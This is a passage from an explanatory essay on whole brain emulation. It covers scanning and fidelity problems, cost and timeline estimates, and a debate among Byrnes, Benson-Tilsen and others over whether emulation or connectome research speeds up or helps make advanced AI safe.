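Roman Bauer of the University of Surrey has proposed a compromise, according to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023). Modellers would grow a standard "blueprint" brain in software, starting from a single simulated cell and following rules like those of real brain development. They would then adjust it to match one person's data, such as an EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Because each EEG electrode picks up the combined activity of a huge number of neurons, the adjusted brain might share the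 person's brain rhythms but would have none of their memories. It would be a generic human that someone would have to raise like a child.

Even a direct scan of the right person could lose memories. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, which Koene wrote with Charl Linssen, points out that proofreaders found signs of missing synapses in the wiring map of a fly larva. In a person, such gaps could erase or distort memories, much as amnesia does. A mouse emulation with working learning rules could relearn its maze, but a person who relearned the facts of their childhood from photographs would not get the memory back.

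The damage from a given error rate depends on where the errors fall. A commenter on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 discussion of a plan to copy a human brain, notes that losing 1% of the brain's neurons could wipe out the whole thalamus. A person might not notice a larger loss spread thinly across the brain.

### What nobody can record from a living person

Researchers can record most of a larval zebrafish's neurons at once, and about 1% of a mouse's. In people, they can record single neurons only in clinical settings and from very small volumes of brain tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of human brain function at the cellular level to remain "permanently out of reach", for physical and ethical reasons. A human brain is large and opaque, and calcium imaging requires genetically altered neurons.

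Modellers would therefore have almost no recordings for fitting or testing a human model. The Allen Institute expects that modellers would have to infer the function of some human neurons from their connections and the molecules they release. The rules for these inferences would have to come from animals, and might not hold in people.

Human data could come from two other places. One is organoids, small clumps of human brain tissue grown from stem cells. David Dalrymple (known as davidad), whose plan the 2023 discussion examined, suggests recording all the activity in a living organoid, then slicing and scanning it. Modellers would try to reproduce the activity from the scan alone. Laboratories could repeat this many times with genetically human cells. But an organoid has no behaviour to observe, so modellers could compare only patterns of activity, whereas a worm might also show whether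 it remembers where it used to find food.

The other source is patients. Koene points to Ted Berger's work on a prosthetic hippocampus, which treats a piece of brain as a black box. Researchers record the spikes that go in and the spikes that come out, then find a formula that turns one into the other. Berger used Volterra expansions, which have this general form:

output(t) = k₀ + Σ k₁(a) x(t−a) + Σ k₂(a, b) x(t−a) x(t−b) + …

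Here x is 1 if a spike arrived at that moment and 0 otherwise. k₁ gives the effect of a single spike that arrived a steps ago, and k₂ gives the extra effect of a pair of spikes. If the formula looks back over 100 time steps of one input, it needs 100 values for single spikes, 4,950 for pairs and 161,700 for triples. Koene warned the 2023 workshop about this kind of rapid growth in the number of values to estimate. He proposes dividing the brain into boxes small enough to describe separately. More patients with implants would mean more human data collected for medical reasons, but each implant covers only a tiny part of the brain.

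### One chance to scan

If researchers discover that a protein they ignored was important, they can stain for it in the next mouse, but the first scan of a person's brain destroys it. Expansion microscopy might allow a partial second attempt, since technicians can wash out one set of labels and apply another while the gel survives, though they could never go back and record the living brain.

The 2023 workshop produced a proposal, called the neural pretty-printer, for testing reconstruction software without any real tissue. Its developers would take an artificial network whose function they know, convert it into realistic neurons and arrange these in a virtual block of tissue. They would then generate fake scans of the block and check whether their software could recover the original network. Foresight Institute puts the cost at $750,000 over six months. This would be a cheap way to catch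 errors in tracing and reconstruction, but it couldn't reveal an unknown biological mechanism, because the virtual tissue would contain only what the developers had put there.

### Small errors and a person's character

Genetic studies suggest that small biological differences can slightly change a mind. The COMT gene codes for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, and Linssen and Koene cite evidence that a common variant is associated with better working memory. Studies of more than 200,000 people have linked hundreds of places in the genome to scores on intelligence tests, each with a tiny effect. Linssen and Koene conclude that inaccuracies in an emulation that are too small to matter individually could together have large effects.

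A human emulation has to meet a much stricter standard than a mouse emulation because it is compared with one individual rather than a species. A mouse emulation with slightly too much dopamine would still be well within the normal range for mice, but the same error in a human emulation might make it unlike the person it came from, even if it stayed within the normal range for people.

Errors in learning rules are worse than errors in a single measurement because their effects accumulate with each new experience. If a faulty rule strengthened one class of synapses by an extra 0.1% each day, and nothing corrected the drift, those synapses would be 44% too strong after a year. Real brains have processes that pull synapses back towards normal, but a modeller would have to get those right as well.

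Koene argues that brains do a lot to make themselves predictable, for instance by sending spikes in bursts and by having groups of neurons do the same job. This is a good reason to expect an emulation to tolerate small errors from one moment to the next, but a weaker reason to expect its character to stay the same for years.

Linssen and Koene propose a battery of tests to check whether an emulation matches the original person. Some would be standard, such as the Stroop test, in which people name the colour a word is printed in while ignoring the word itself. Others would test private memories. A matching emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too.

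They also expect that becoming software would itself change a person's wishes and personality, which they see as a reason to test soon after the copy starts running. But a test on the first day can't detect a learning rule that goes wrong over months. A test after a year could, but nobody would know how much of the change came from the faulty rule and how much from a very strange year as software. With mice, experimenters could raise littermates in similar surroundings for comparison, but the person who was scanned isn't available to compare with the copy.

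### A substitute for the body

A person's brain constantly receives signals from the lungs, heart, gut and skin, and hormones from the blood. An engineer who wants a mouse emulation only as a starting point for building AI can disconnect such signals one at a time and check whether the emulation still learns. But a copied person has to stay sane, and might feel as if they were suffocating without signals that their lungs were filling.

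Koene doesn't regard this as an obstacle to emulation. In the interview with Muehlhauser, he treats the brain's boundary as another modelling choice, and accepts that a copy may need at least sight and the perception of arms and legs. People paralysed from the neck down remain themselves, which supports his view, although they keep their faces, hormones and heartbeat. A critic of davidad's plan guessed that simulating a body and surroundings would add about 50% to the computing power needed, which is a minor increase if the guess is roughly right. It is harder to predict whether a mind could live comfortably in a simulated body and surroundings for years, and Linssen and Koene warn that crude emulations could suffer from mental disorders that do not exist in nature.

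### What each species can test

Most plans work upwards through larger brains, so that researchers make their mistakes on animals.

| Species | What a successful emulation would show | What it would leave untested |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | The whole process works, from scan to behaviour | Networks of spiking neurons |
| Fly or larval fish | Structure can predict spikes, actions and simple memories | The mammalian cortex and hippocampus |
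| Mouse | A mammal's memories survive a scan, though nobody recorded most of its neurons | Primate cells and circuits, and subtle traits of character |
| Monkey | The method works on a primate and stays accurate for years | Language, a life story and the subject's own account |

Koene thinks the worm is a poor first step. Its neurons mostly don't spike, and each has its own specialised job, so he compares its 302 neurons to 302 separate brain regions. He prefers the fly, which sees and walks on limbs as mammals do. In 2014 he guessed that a first draft of a fly emulation was at least 15 to 17 years away, which means 2029 to 2031 at the earliest. In May 2026 the Allen Institute estimated that emulations of the fly and the larval zebrafish were both three to eight years away, which means 2029 to 2034, and that human emulation was a few decades away.

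Animal experiments can also test, up to a point, whether an emulation preserves individuality. Experimenters could teach two mice different mazes, scan both brains and see whether each emulation could run the maze its mouse had learned. One group at the 2023 workshop planned to start with the simplest system that has a memory, copy it and check that the copy still had the memory. A clear success in mice would be strong evidence that a scan can preserve what an individual animal has learned.

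Some risks of human emulation would remain no matter how many mice and monkeys had been emulated. Human neurons differ from those of other animals in their shapes and active genes, so a rule that predicts function from structure in a macaque could be slightly wrong in a person. Animals also have no sense of humour or religious beliefs, so emulating them wouldn't show whether the method preserves such traits. Nor could an emulated animal report that its memories felt like someone else's.

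Human emulation also carries a philosophical risk. *Whole Brain Emulation: Invasive vs. Non-Invasive Methods* argues that scanning and reconstructing a brain does not preserve personal identity, because the earlier and later selves lack the right kind of causal connection. Even a perfect emulation of a monkey would not settle that argument. An engineer building a non-human AI can ignore it, along with most of the other risks that animal emulation leaves unresolved.

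### How much Koene and davidad would need to understand

Koene denies that the 2008 roadmap was a plan. He thinks it dealt almost entirely with collecting structural data and neglected how to work out what an unknown piece of brain does. He proposes the black-box method for this, supported by connectivity maps and large recordings. He has a hunch that most of an emulation could work at the level of spikes, with more detail in some places. He doubts that researchers must map every protein throughout a brain, but expects them to study each kind thoroughly in representative samples.

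Koene largely equates having a good predictive model of a component with understanding it. His approach requires more understanding than the 2008 roadmap does, because modellers would know what each component does as well as what it contains. Byrnes thinks Koene expects people to understand the brain's algorithms before they can emulate a human. If that happens, AI developers would have the knowledge they want before the first person is emulated.

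Davidad puts more weight on measurement. He argues that people react quickly, so individual neurons must respond faster still. Chemicals diffuse too slowly to carry signals much further than across a synapse, so the rest of the fast processing must be electrical. Voltage differences exist only across membranes, so a project can ignore most of what lies inside the cell, but it would still have to measure the membrane proteins that a wiring map leaves out. Machine learning would then find the equations that link a labelled scan to the activity of living tissue. Davidad put the chance that membrane proteins would be a serious obstacle at about 70%, and the chance that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, would be one at about 30%.

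He estimated what imaging would cost under two versions of the plan. Both expand 1,400 cubic centimetres of human tissue 11-fold in each direction, to about 1.9 cubic metres, and finish in ten years.

| | Light-sheet microscopes | Synchrotron X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on expanded tissue | 10,000 cubic micrometres a second | 60 seconds per cubic millimetre, after a hoped-for tenfold improvement |
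| Machines needed | 600,000 | 300 beamlines |
| Price of each | $200,000 | $10 million |
| Total | $120 billion | $3 billion |

Neither total includes research or running costs. The X-ray version is 40 times cheaper but can label very few kinds of protein. It would work only if a cell's shape and the size of its synapses were enough to predict its proteins. To find out, researchers would first need to label proteins in samples from every area of the brain. So more knowledge of how brains are built could save over $100 billion.

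The larger figure now looks too high. Sandberg noted in the same discussion that if the price of a microscope fell by 20% with every doubling of production, the last ones would cost 1.4% of the first. The fast light-sheet system, which nobody has built yet, would need only about 1,600 machines to do the job in ten years. Robert McIntyre of Nectome told the 2023 workshop that a project could scan every synapse in a human brain within a year for under $100 million. That is less than a thousandth of davidad's figure for microscopes, and the workshop's summary includes no calculation to support it.

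Several readers objected that the argument from speed covers only fast dynamics, not learning. Davidad replied that he had often said copies made by any method he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. He added that he was no longer pursuing uploading, partly because he doubted that even copies able to learn would be enough to make advanced AI safe.

One participant asked whether a copy of a maths olympiad gold medallist, made just before the exam with every synapse frozen, would still win. Byrnes had no firm view, but replied that the medallist had done most of the learning in the months before. He argued that a frozen copy of a great physicist could explain known physics very well but could not build up the new knowledge that a groundbreaking paper requires.

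### A capable mind that is not a human emulation

That frozen physicist has one person's memories but cannot learn, whereas an enlarged and retrained animal emulation might be able to learn a great deal without having any person's memories.

| | A capable non-human mind needs | A human emulation also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rules | Rules that work | The rules human brains use, accurate for years |
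| Connection strengths | Any values that training produces | One person's values |
| Drives | Any reward that makes it learn | That person's wants, fears and attachments |
| Brain chemistry | Enough to keep the system stable | Enough to preserve character |
| Body | A way to receive tasks and give answers | A substitute the person can live with |
| Tests | Good performance | A match with someone who is no longer there |

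A system could therefore lack everything in the last column and still be a powerful mind. In *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default*, Benson-Tilsen describes one that behaves like a person for 30 seconds, then slowly drifts away from human behavior because its makers filled the gaps in its learning with machine-learned substitutes that work but aren't human. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes suggests that the brain probably does some useful things through mechanisms nobody will ever understand. An AI developer can replace those mechanisms or do without them, but someone copying a person may have to reproduce them.

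The threshold claim depends on this difference. According to the claim, researchers will at some point have what the middle column requires but still lack much of what the last one does. Work on animals leads towards that position because it can supply learning rules and circuits but never a particular person's memories. The claim would fail if a brain could learn only when the human details were exactly right. Ordinary human variation is good evidence against this. People differ in hundreds of gene variants that affect the brain, and they take drugs, age and suffer injuries, yet nearly all of them can learn a language and a trade. Errors of that size could therefore prevent an emulation from reproducing a particular person but still leave it very capable.

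## Which comes first, and whether to pursue the work

A powerful non-human mind takes less to build than a human emulation, so it will probably be possible sooner. People who worry about advanced AI made that forecast more than ten years ago, before anyone had mapped even an adult fly's brain. They still disagree about whether the forecast is a reason to avoid emulation research.

### Early forecasts of the order

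Many of them originally hoped that emulations would come first. Salamon reports in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that in an informal poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, the vast majority of workshop participants thought emulation would be a safer way to reach human-level AI. One reason was that psychologists already know a good deal about people, which would help a project choose whose brains to copy. Emulations could also run fast and in many copies, so they could more easily monitor later, less human AI.

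Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser then reported on a more cautious two-day workshop that followed the 2011 summit. The group expected brain-like AI, called neuromorphic AI in texts of the time, to arrive before human emulation. It put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14% if AI built from scratch came first. The group used timing as the tiebreaker. Its best guess was that humanity should not speed up work on emulation, because doing so would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner and leave less time to prepare for them. Salamon and Muehlhauser admitted that their way of collecting opinions had many shortcomings.

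One reader objected that knowing how neurons work leaves an engineer about as far from AI as knowing how transistors work. Another replied that evolution has already shaped neurons for intelligence, that the brain is a working example of how to connect them, and that researchers will be able to simulate its simpler parts before the whole.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about timing. They thought emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. With less confidence, they suggested that researchers scan brains before fully understanding them, so that more emulations could start running at once. They were mainly concerned about how emulations would change the world, whereas workshop participants were concerned about what else the research might produce.

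They also tentatively favoured open research and free software, provided owners can secure the computers that run emulations. Openness looks worse if the main danger is that AI developers will use partial results, because they would get each result as soon as it exists.

Bostrom (2014) argued in *Superintelligence* that even if it would be best for emulation to arrive as soon as possible, it doesn't follow that anyone should push for it, because the push might produce brain-like AI instead. The reading notes *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quote the book's forecast that AI would "fairly likely" arrive first even if emulation research went quickly, because developers could build on partial emulations. Bostrom wrote in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that the research would probably lead first to brain-like AI, then to a crude emulation with "a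 distorted human-ish mind", and only later to a faithful copy of a person.

Bostrom considered brain-like AI less safe than either emulation or AI designed from scratch. Success with emulation wouldn't end the danger, because people would still face a second transition, from emulations to more powerful AI.

### Sandberg's model of arrival dates

The arguments about order give no dates. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated when human emulation might arrive, without asking whether AI would arrive before it. In each of 100,000 simulated futures:

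arrival date = the latest of (computing power, scanning, neuroscience)

The program drew each date at random from ranges that Sandberg chose. The date for sufficient computing power depended on how much detail an emulation needs, a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a projection from past improvements in computers. Serious work on scanning would start within 30 years and take about ten years, give or take ten. The time needed to turn scans into working models was much less certain, with a spread of 30 years. Sandberg ran the model with two sets of data on past computers.

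| | Main data | Older data |
|---|---|---|
| Median arrival | 2064 | 2059 |
| Middle half of arrivals | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 |
| Arrival before 2040 | 2.4% | 10% |
| Computing power arrives last | 56% | 32% |
| Scanning arrives last | 8% | 17% |
| Neuroscience arrives last | 35% | 51% |
| Computing power never suffices | 20% | 51% |

The dates apply only to futures in which emulation succeeds, and Sandberg says to take them "with a great deal of salt". The bottlenecks are more useful for the threshold question. If computing power arrives last, researchers will be able to emulate small animals long before they can emulate people. A human emulation needs about 770 times as much hardware as a mouse emulation, so if computing power per dollar doubled every two years, an AI company would have about 19 years to experiment with emulated mice. If neuroscience arrives last, success could come suddenly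 after a long period without apparent progress. A discovery that made mouse emulation work might then make human emulation work soon afterwards, for anyone who already had a human scan.

Computing power now looks like a much smaller obstacle than it did in 2014, because AI companies already operate clusters large enough for a human emulation. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* forecasts that the world's AI chips could run 2,000 human emulations by the end of 2026 if they were used for nothing else. Unless emulation requires far more detail than the memo assumes, the remaining obstacles are neuroscience and scanning.

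### Powerful AI without connectomes

The early forecasters were right that human emulation would not come first, but the reason was progress in large neural networks, not partial emulations turning into AI. These networks were developed almost entirely without wiring maps. Emulation has progressed only as far as incomplete models of insects.

The memo sorts 20 important advances in AI by how much neuroscience influenced them. It finds that neuroscience strongly influenced two: the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks (1989) that process images. Five have a weak connection to neuroscience, and the other 13 have none, including the transformer, the design behind language models. In one case, AI influenced neuroscience, although the borrowing is supposed to have gone the other way. Computer scientists developed temporal-difference learning, a way of learning to predict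 rewards, in the 1980s, and neuroscientists found nearly a decade later that dopamine neurons seem to do something similar.

By late 2026, the best AI models could often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they wrote most of the code at the companies that build them. They had also solved famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. This weakens Byrnes's contrast between language models, which apply what people already know, and animals, which work out something new. Mathematics is a favourable case because a computer can check a proof, but the results are still new knowledge.

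### When a mouse or a human might follow

Schons expects a good emulation of a fly or a larval fish within three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that succeeds, a first convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these numbers optimistic and says the costs could easily be ten times higher. The mouse could also take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which would put human emulation between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. Sandberg's median of 2064 falls between Schons's optimistic date for human emulation and that later range.

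Both of Schons's mammal brain models would be generic, assembled from many individuals' data, without the memories of any particular animal or person. His late-2040s date is therefore for a generic human brain model, and a copy of a particular person would take longer.

AI could shorten these timelines, but Schons doubts it will do so by much. Emulation has dozens of interdependent steps, and many involve handling tissue at a pace set by chemistry. Experimenters also need skills that take years to learn at the bench.

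The memo tests this by supposing that AI able to do all human intellectual work arrived tomorrow. Tracing neurons and designing experiments would become quick and cheap. But neurons grown for experiments on learning rules would still take one to three months to mature, and preparing a brain for scanning would take several weeks. The project would also have to check its methods on mice before destroying a human brain. The memo estimates that the project would take a minimum of about six months, assuming some $10 billion of equipment and everything working the first time. It would more likely take over a year, especially if the project also tested its methods on monkeys.

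Its author expects such AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. If so, human brain emulation would almost certainly come after the AI, but a mouse emulation in the 2030s could arrive at about the same time. The threshold claim could then be true but have little effect, because an AI company would already know what it might have learned from the emulation.

### What brain research could still add

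Brains still have some advantages over AI. They learn from much less data, use very little power, and keep learning throughout life.

An emulation would not automatically have these advantages. A frozen emulation would not learn at all. A human emulation would use an estimated 14 megawatts, 700,000 times what a real brain uses, so energy savings would have to come from different chips or from a simpler algorithm extracted from the emulation.

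The brain's solutions may also not be the best ones. The memo argues that evolution could use only learning methods that cells and chemistry allow, and that much of the brain's processing has nothing to do with abstract thought. This is a good reason to expect AI to surpass brains eventually, but it is weaker evidence that AI developers have nothing left to learn from brains, since brains learn from so little data despite these limits.

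Flourish, which raised its $500 million in June 2026, is the main commercial bet that they do. One of its neuroscientists says the company wants to collect data "across the nano, micro, and meso scales", from molecules up to circuits, to find the brain's core algorithm. By the memo's figures, its funding equals 5 to 25 years of the world's current spending on brain emulation. Flourish does not need to finish an emulation, so its success would support the weak version of the threshold claim. Its failure could mean that the algorithm is hard to find or that there is no single algorithm.

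### Benson-Tilsen: harmful until it fully succeeds

Benson-Tilsen thinks a true human emulation would be very good for humanity, because an emulated person could make themselves more intelligent and then prevent a disaster with AI. But he expects any project that solves between 5% and 95% of the problem to do harm, because AI developers could use its partial emulations long before it produced a person. Most projects that make progress will stop in that range.

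He draws on the history of AI safety research, which in his view has sped up AI without working out how to make it safe. Funders could not tell in advance which projects would have this effect, and he doubts that they would judge brain emulation projects any better. By the same standard, he now thinks that a well-known theoretical paper he co-wrote probably should not have been published.

Could a partial success be useful enough to justify the risk? One commenter suggested copying people as they are at one moment, running each copy briefly, and having many copies pass work to one another. In principle, this could get a lot of thinking out of emulations that stay human for only a short time. Benson-Tilsen is quite sceptical that it would work with copies that last two minutes, or even 30. He finds five or ten hours more plausible, though it might take 100 to 10,000 times as much computation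 as letting people do the work normally. A month would probably be enough. These are guesses, but they suggest that frozen emulations would not help much, since nobody expects one to behave like a person for hours.

Another commenter thought Benson-Tilsen was too optimistic about complete success. People who could copy and improve themselves would have enormous power over everyone else, and societies with large inequalities of power have seldom treated the weak well. If so, even the final stage of the research has a serious danger of its own.

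Benson-Tilsen allows some exceptions. If Flourish or the Astera Institute had already found the brain's dangerous algorithms but had not yet turned them into powerful AI, an emulation project could leak little that was new, and it might be worth racing to finish one.

### Byrnes: map the parts that set the drives

Byrnes agrees that a project to build true human emulations would be harmful by default, but he wants more money for connectomics. He thinks it matters a great deal that scientists understand the hypothalamus and brainstem before the cortex, ideally long before. If they understand the cortex first, he thinks people will have a powerful learning system without knowing how to give it something like compassion.

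Byrnes sees the opposite happening now. Nearly all the neuroscientists who are good at algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. They ask how a reward signal changes what an animal has learned, while Byrnes wants to know how the brain calculates the reward. AI developers have little reason to find out, because they can build a powerful system without knowing.

A wiring map should help much more with the second question, because it could show which of the few thousand specialised cell groups in the hypothalamus and brainstem are worth slow laboratory work. Byrnes would prefer a human map, because the drives behind human social behaviour may differ even from those of chimpanzees.

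In 2023 he hoped for complete maps of the human brain in the 2030s. He now talks of a bare-bones one in about 2040, or after 2050 if money is short. He thinks superintelligent AI is only somewhat more likely than not to arrive within 20 years, but the map might still come too late. He argues that because the work takes decades, it has to start early to be useful even if superintelligent AI arrives late enough to leave time for it.

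The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has published a proposal along these lines, to map mammalian brains to help make AI safe. A White House document on funding priorities has since cited it. Benson-Tilsen objects that while safety researchers were extracting a little useful information from a mouse's brain, somebody else could use the same data to build a mouse emulation and enlarge its cortex. Byrnes replies, as he does about wiring maps in general, that the data would add little to what is already known about the cortex.

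They also disagree about whether drives can be understood separately from the core of intelligence. Benson-Tilsen suspects that research which avoids that core is safe because it leaves out the hard part, what happens to a mind's values when the mind can change itself. Byrnes thinks this sets the standard too high. Parents can't predict or control what the next generation will decide, but they can try to raise children with good dispositions, and he would settle for the same with AI.

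Byrnes makes the stronger case about wiring maps alone, since a map of the hypothalamus would tell an AI developer very little about how a cortex learns. His argument is weaker for a mouse emulation project, which would also have to measure learning rules. A funder who accepts his reasoning could pay to map the hypothalamus and brainstem first and leave most of the cortex until later.

### Eon: helping people keep up with AI

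Eon argues that emulation could help humans keep up with AI. Foresight Institute made a related argument in 2023, that software based directly on human brains would share human aims simply because of its origin. Schons began his research with a similar hope, but says he is now less sure of it because AI is moving so fast. He now puts more weight on what emulations could do for medicine and neuroscience.

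Emulated people would probably struggle to compete with AI models because they need far more computing power. One per cent of the AI chips expected at the end of 2026 could run about 20 emulated people, each perhaps five times as fast as a living person at best. The same chips could run tens of thousands of copies of a leading AI model. Future chips will be cheaper, but that will help AI models too.

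An emulation might not share human aims either. According to the memo, an imperfect copy might behave like someone drunk or insane. Even a perfect copy would live in circumstances no human has experienced. Researchers can also examine and test an AI model far more freely than they could a person. This doesn't make the model trustworthy, but it means that human origin alone doesn't make an emulation the safer choice.

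Byrnes supports and is hopeful about Eon's work on mapping connectomes, but he doubts that Eon will be able to turn the maps into emulations.

### What $100 million would buy

The memo's estimate that $100 million would bring advanced AI forward by about a day comes from two guesses. Neuroscience is responsible for about 3% of AI progress, and $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience:

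0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

The high estimate is four days, assuming 10% for each factor. The memo's 10% figure for neuroscience's contribution is based on a one-in-five chance per decade of a discovery that brings AI forward by five years.

An average like this can hide the sudden breakthrough that worries Benson-Tilsen, because a 1-in-2,300 chance of bringing powerful AI forward by five years also averages 0.8 days. The same formula gives about four days for Flourish's $500 million, though its investors are presumably hoping for the rare case of an effect measured in years.

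The estimated benefit is small because once AI can do research as well as people, it will quickly redo most of what emulation researchers have done by then. The table shows how much an extra $100 million spent before such AI arrives would shorten the time from its arrival to human emulation.

| Years until such AI | Other emulation spending by then | Share from the extra $100 million | Time saved by the whole field | Time saved by the extra $100 million |
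|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 months | 0.25 months |
| 5 | $250 million | 30% | 1 month | 0.3 months |
| 10 | $600 million | 15% | 2 months | 0.3 months |
| 20 | $3 billion | 3% | 3 months | 0.1 months |

The investment saves about a week at most, and that result depends directly on the figures in the fourth column, which are guesses. The calculation also covers only human emulation as a way to reduce the risks of AI, so it leaves out the value of a mouse emulation to medicine, or of a hypothalamus map to Byrnes.

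### If AI development paused

The memo finds a use for emulated people only if governments agree to halt AI development. Otherwise AI will have moved well ahead by the time emulations are ready. Even during a halt, a faster start helps only if the halt would have collapsed in the short period that the investment saves. If the chance of collapse each month is h, building emulations takes T months and the investment saves Δ months, the probability of this is about:

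hΔ e^(−hT)

With T at 12 months and Δ at 0.3 months, this is never more than 0.9%. It peaks when the halt has a one-in-twelve chance of collapsing each month, because a very stable halt would last long enough anyway and a very fragile one would collapse too soon. The memo uses 0.3% as a more realistic figure. It puts the chance of a world in which such a halt happens and emulations are useful at 1%, and its guess is that having them in time would then reduce the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying these three numbers gives a risk reduction of 0.0003 percentage points for $100 million. If the chance of such a world were 20% instead of 1%, the benefit would be 20 times larger.

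The commenter who dismissed the runaway mouse thinks that once governments have banned AI research, funding emulation is the safest thing they could do. Eon's hope would also be more realistic, because people would have decades to catch up with an AI that had stopped improving. Benson-Tilsen disagrees because he considers emulation research to be AI research. He thinks it would keep producing dangerous algorithms during the ban and help end the ban. He wants a long pause, supported by treaties and strong social disapproval of the research, and would rather people used the time to find biological ways to increase human intelligence.

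A pause would strengthen Byrnes's case for mapping the hypothalamus, because researchers would have time to finish the maps and use them. But he doubts that any pause would cover the research he fears most, which people can do with small models and publish freely. Some researchers looking for a successor to language models already present their work as safer, and he expects them to tell campaigners for a pause that they are on the same side.

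Flourish could benefit from a pause that restricted only language models or very large clusters of chips. Investors and researchers would have more reason to look for a different kind of AI, and the rules might not cover a startup studying mouse brains. If the startup found an algorithm as efficient as Byrnes expects, one that could run on a single gaming PC, regulators could not enforce the pause by counting chips.
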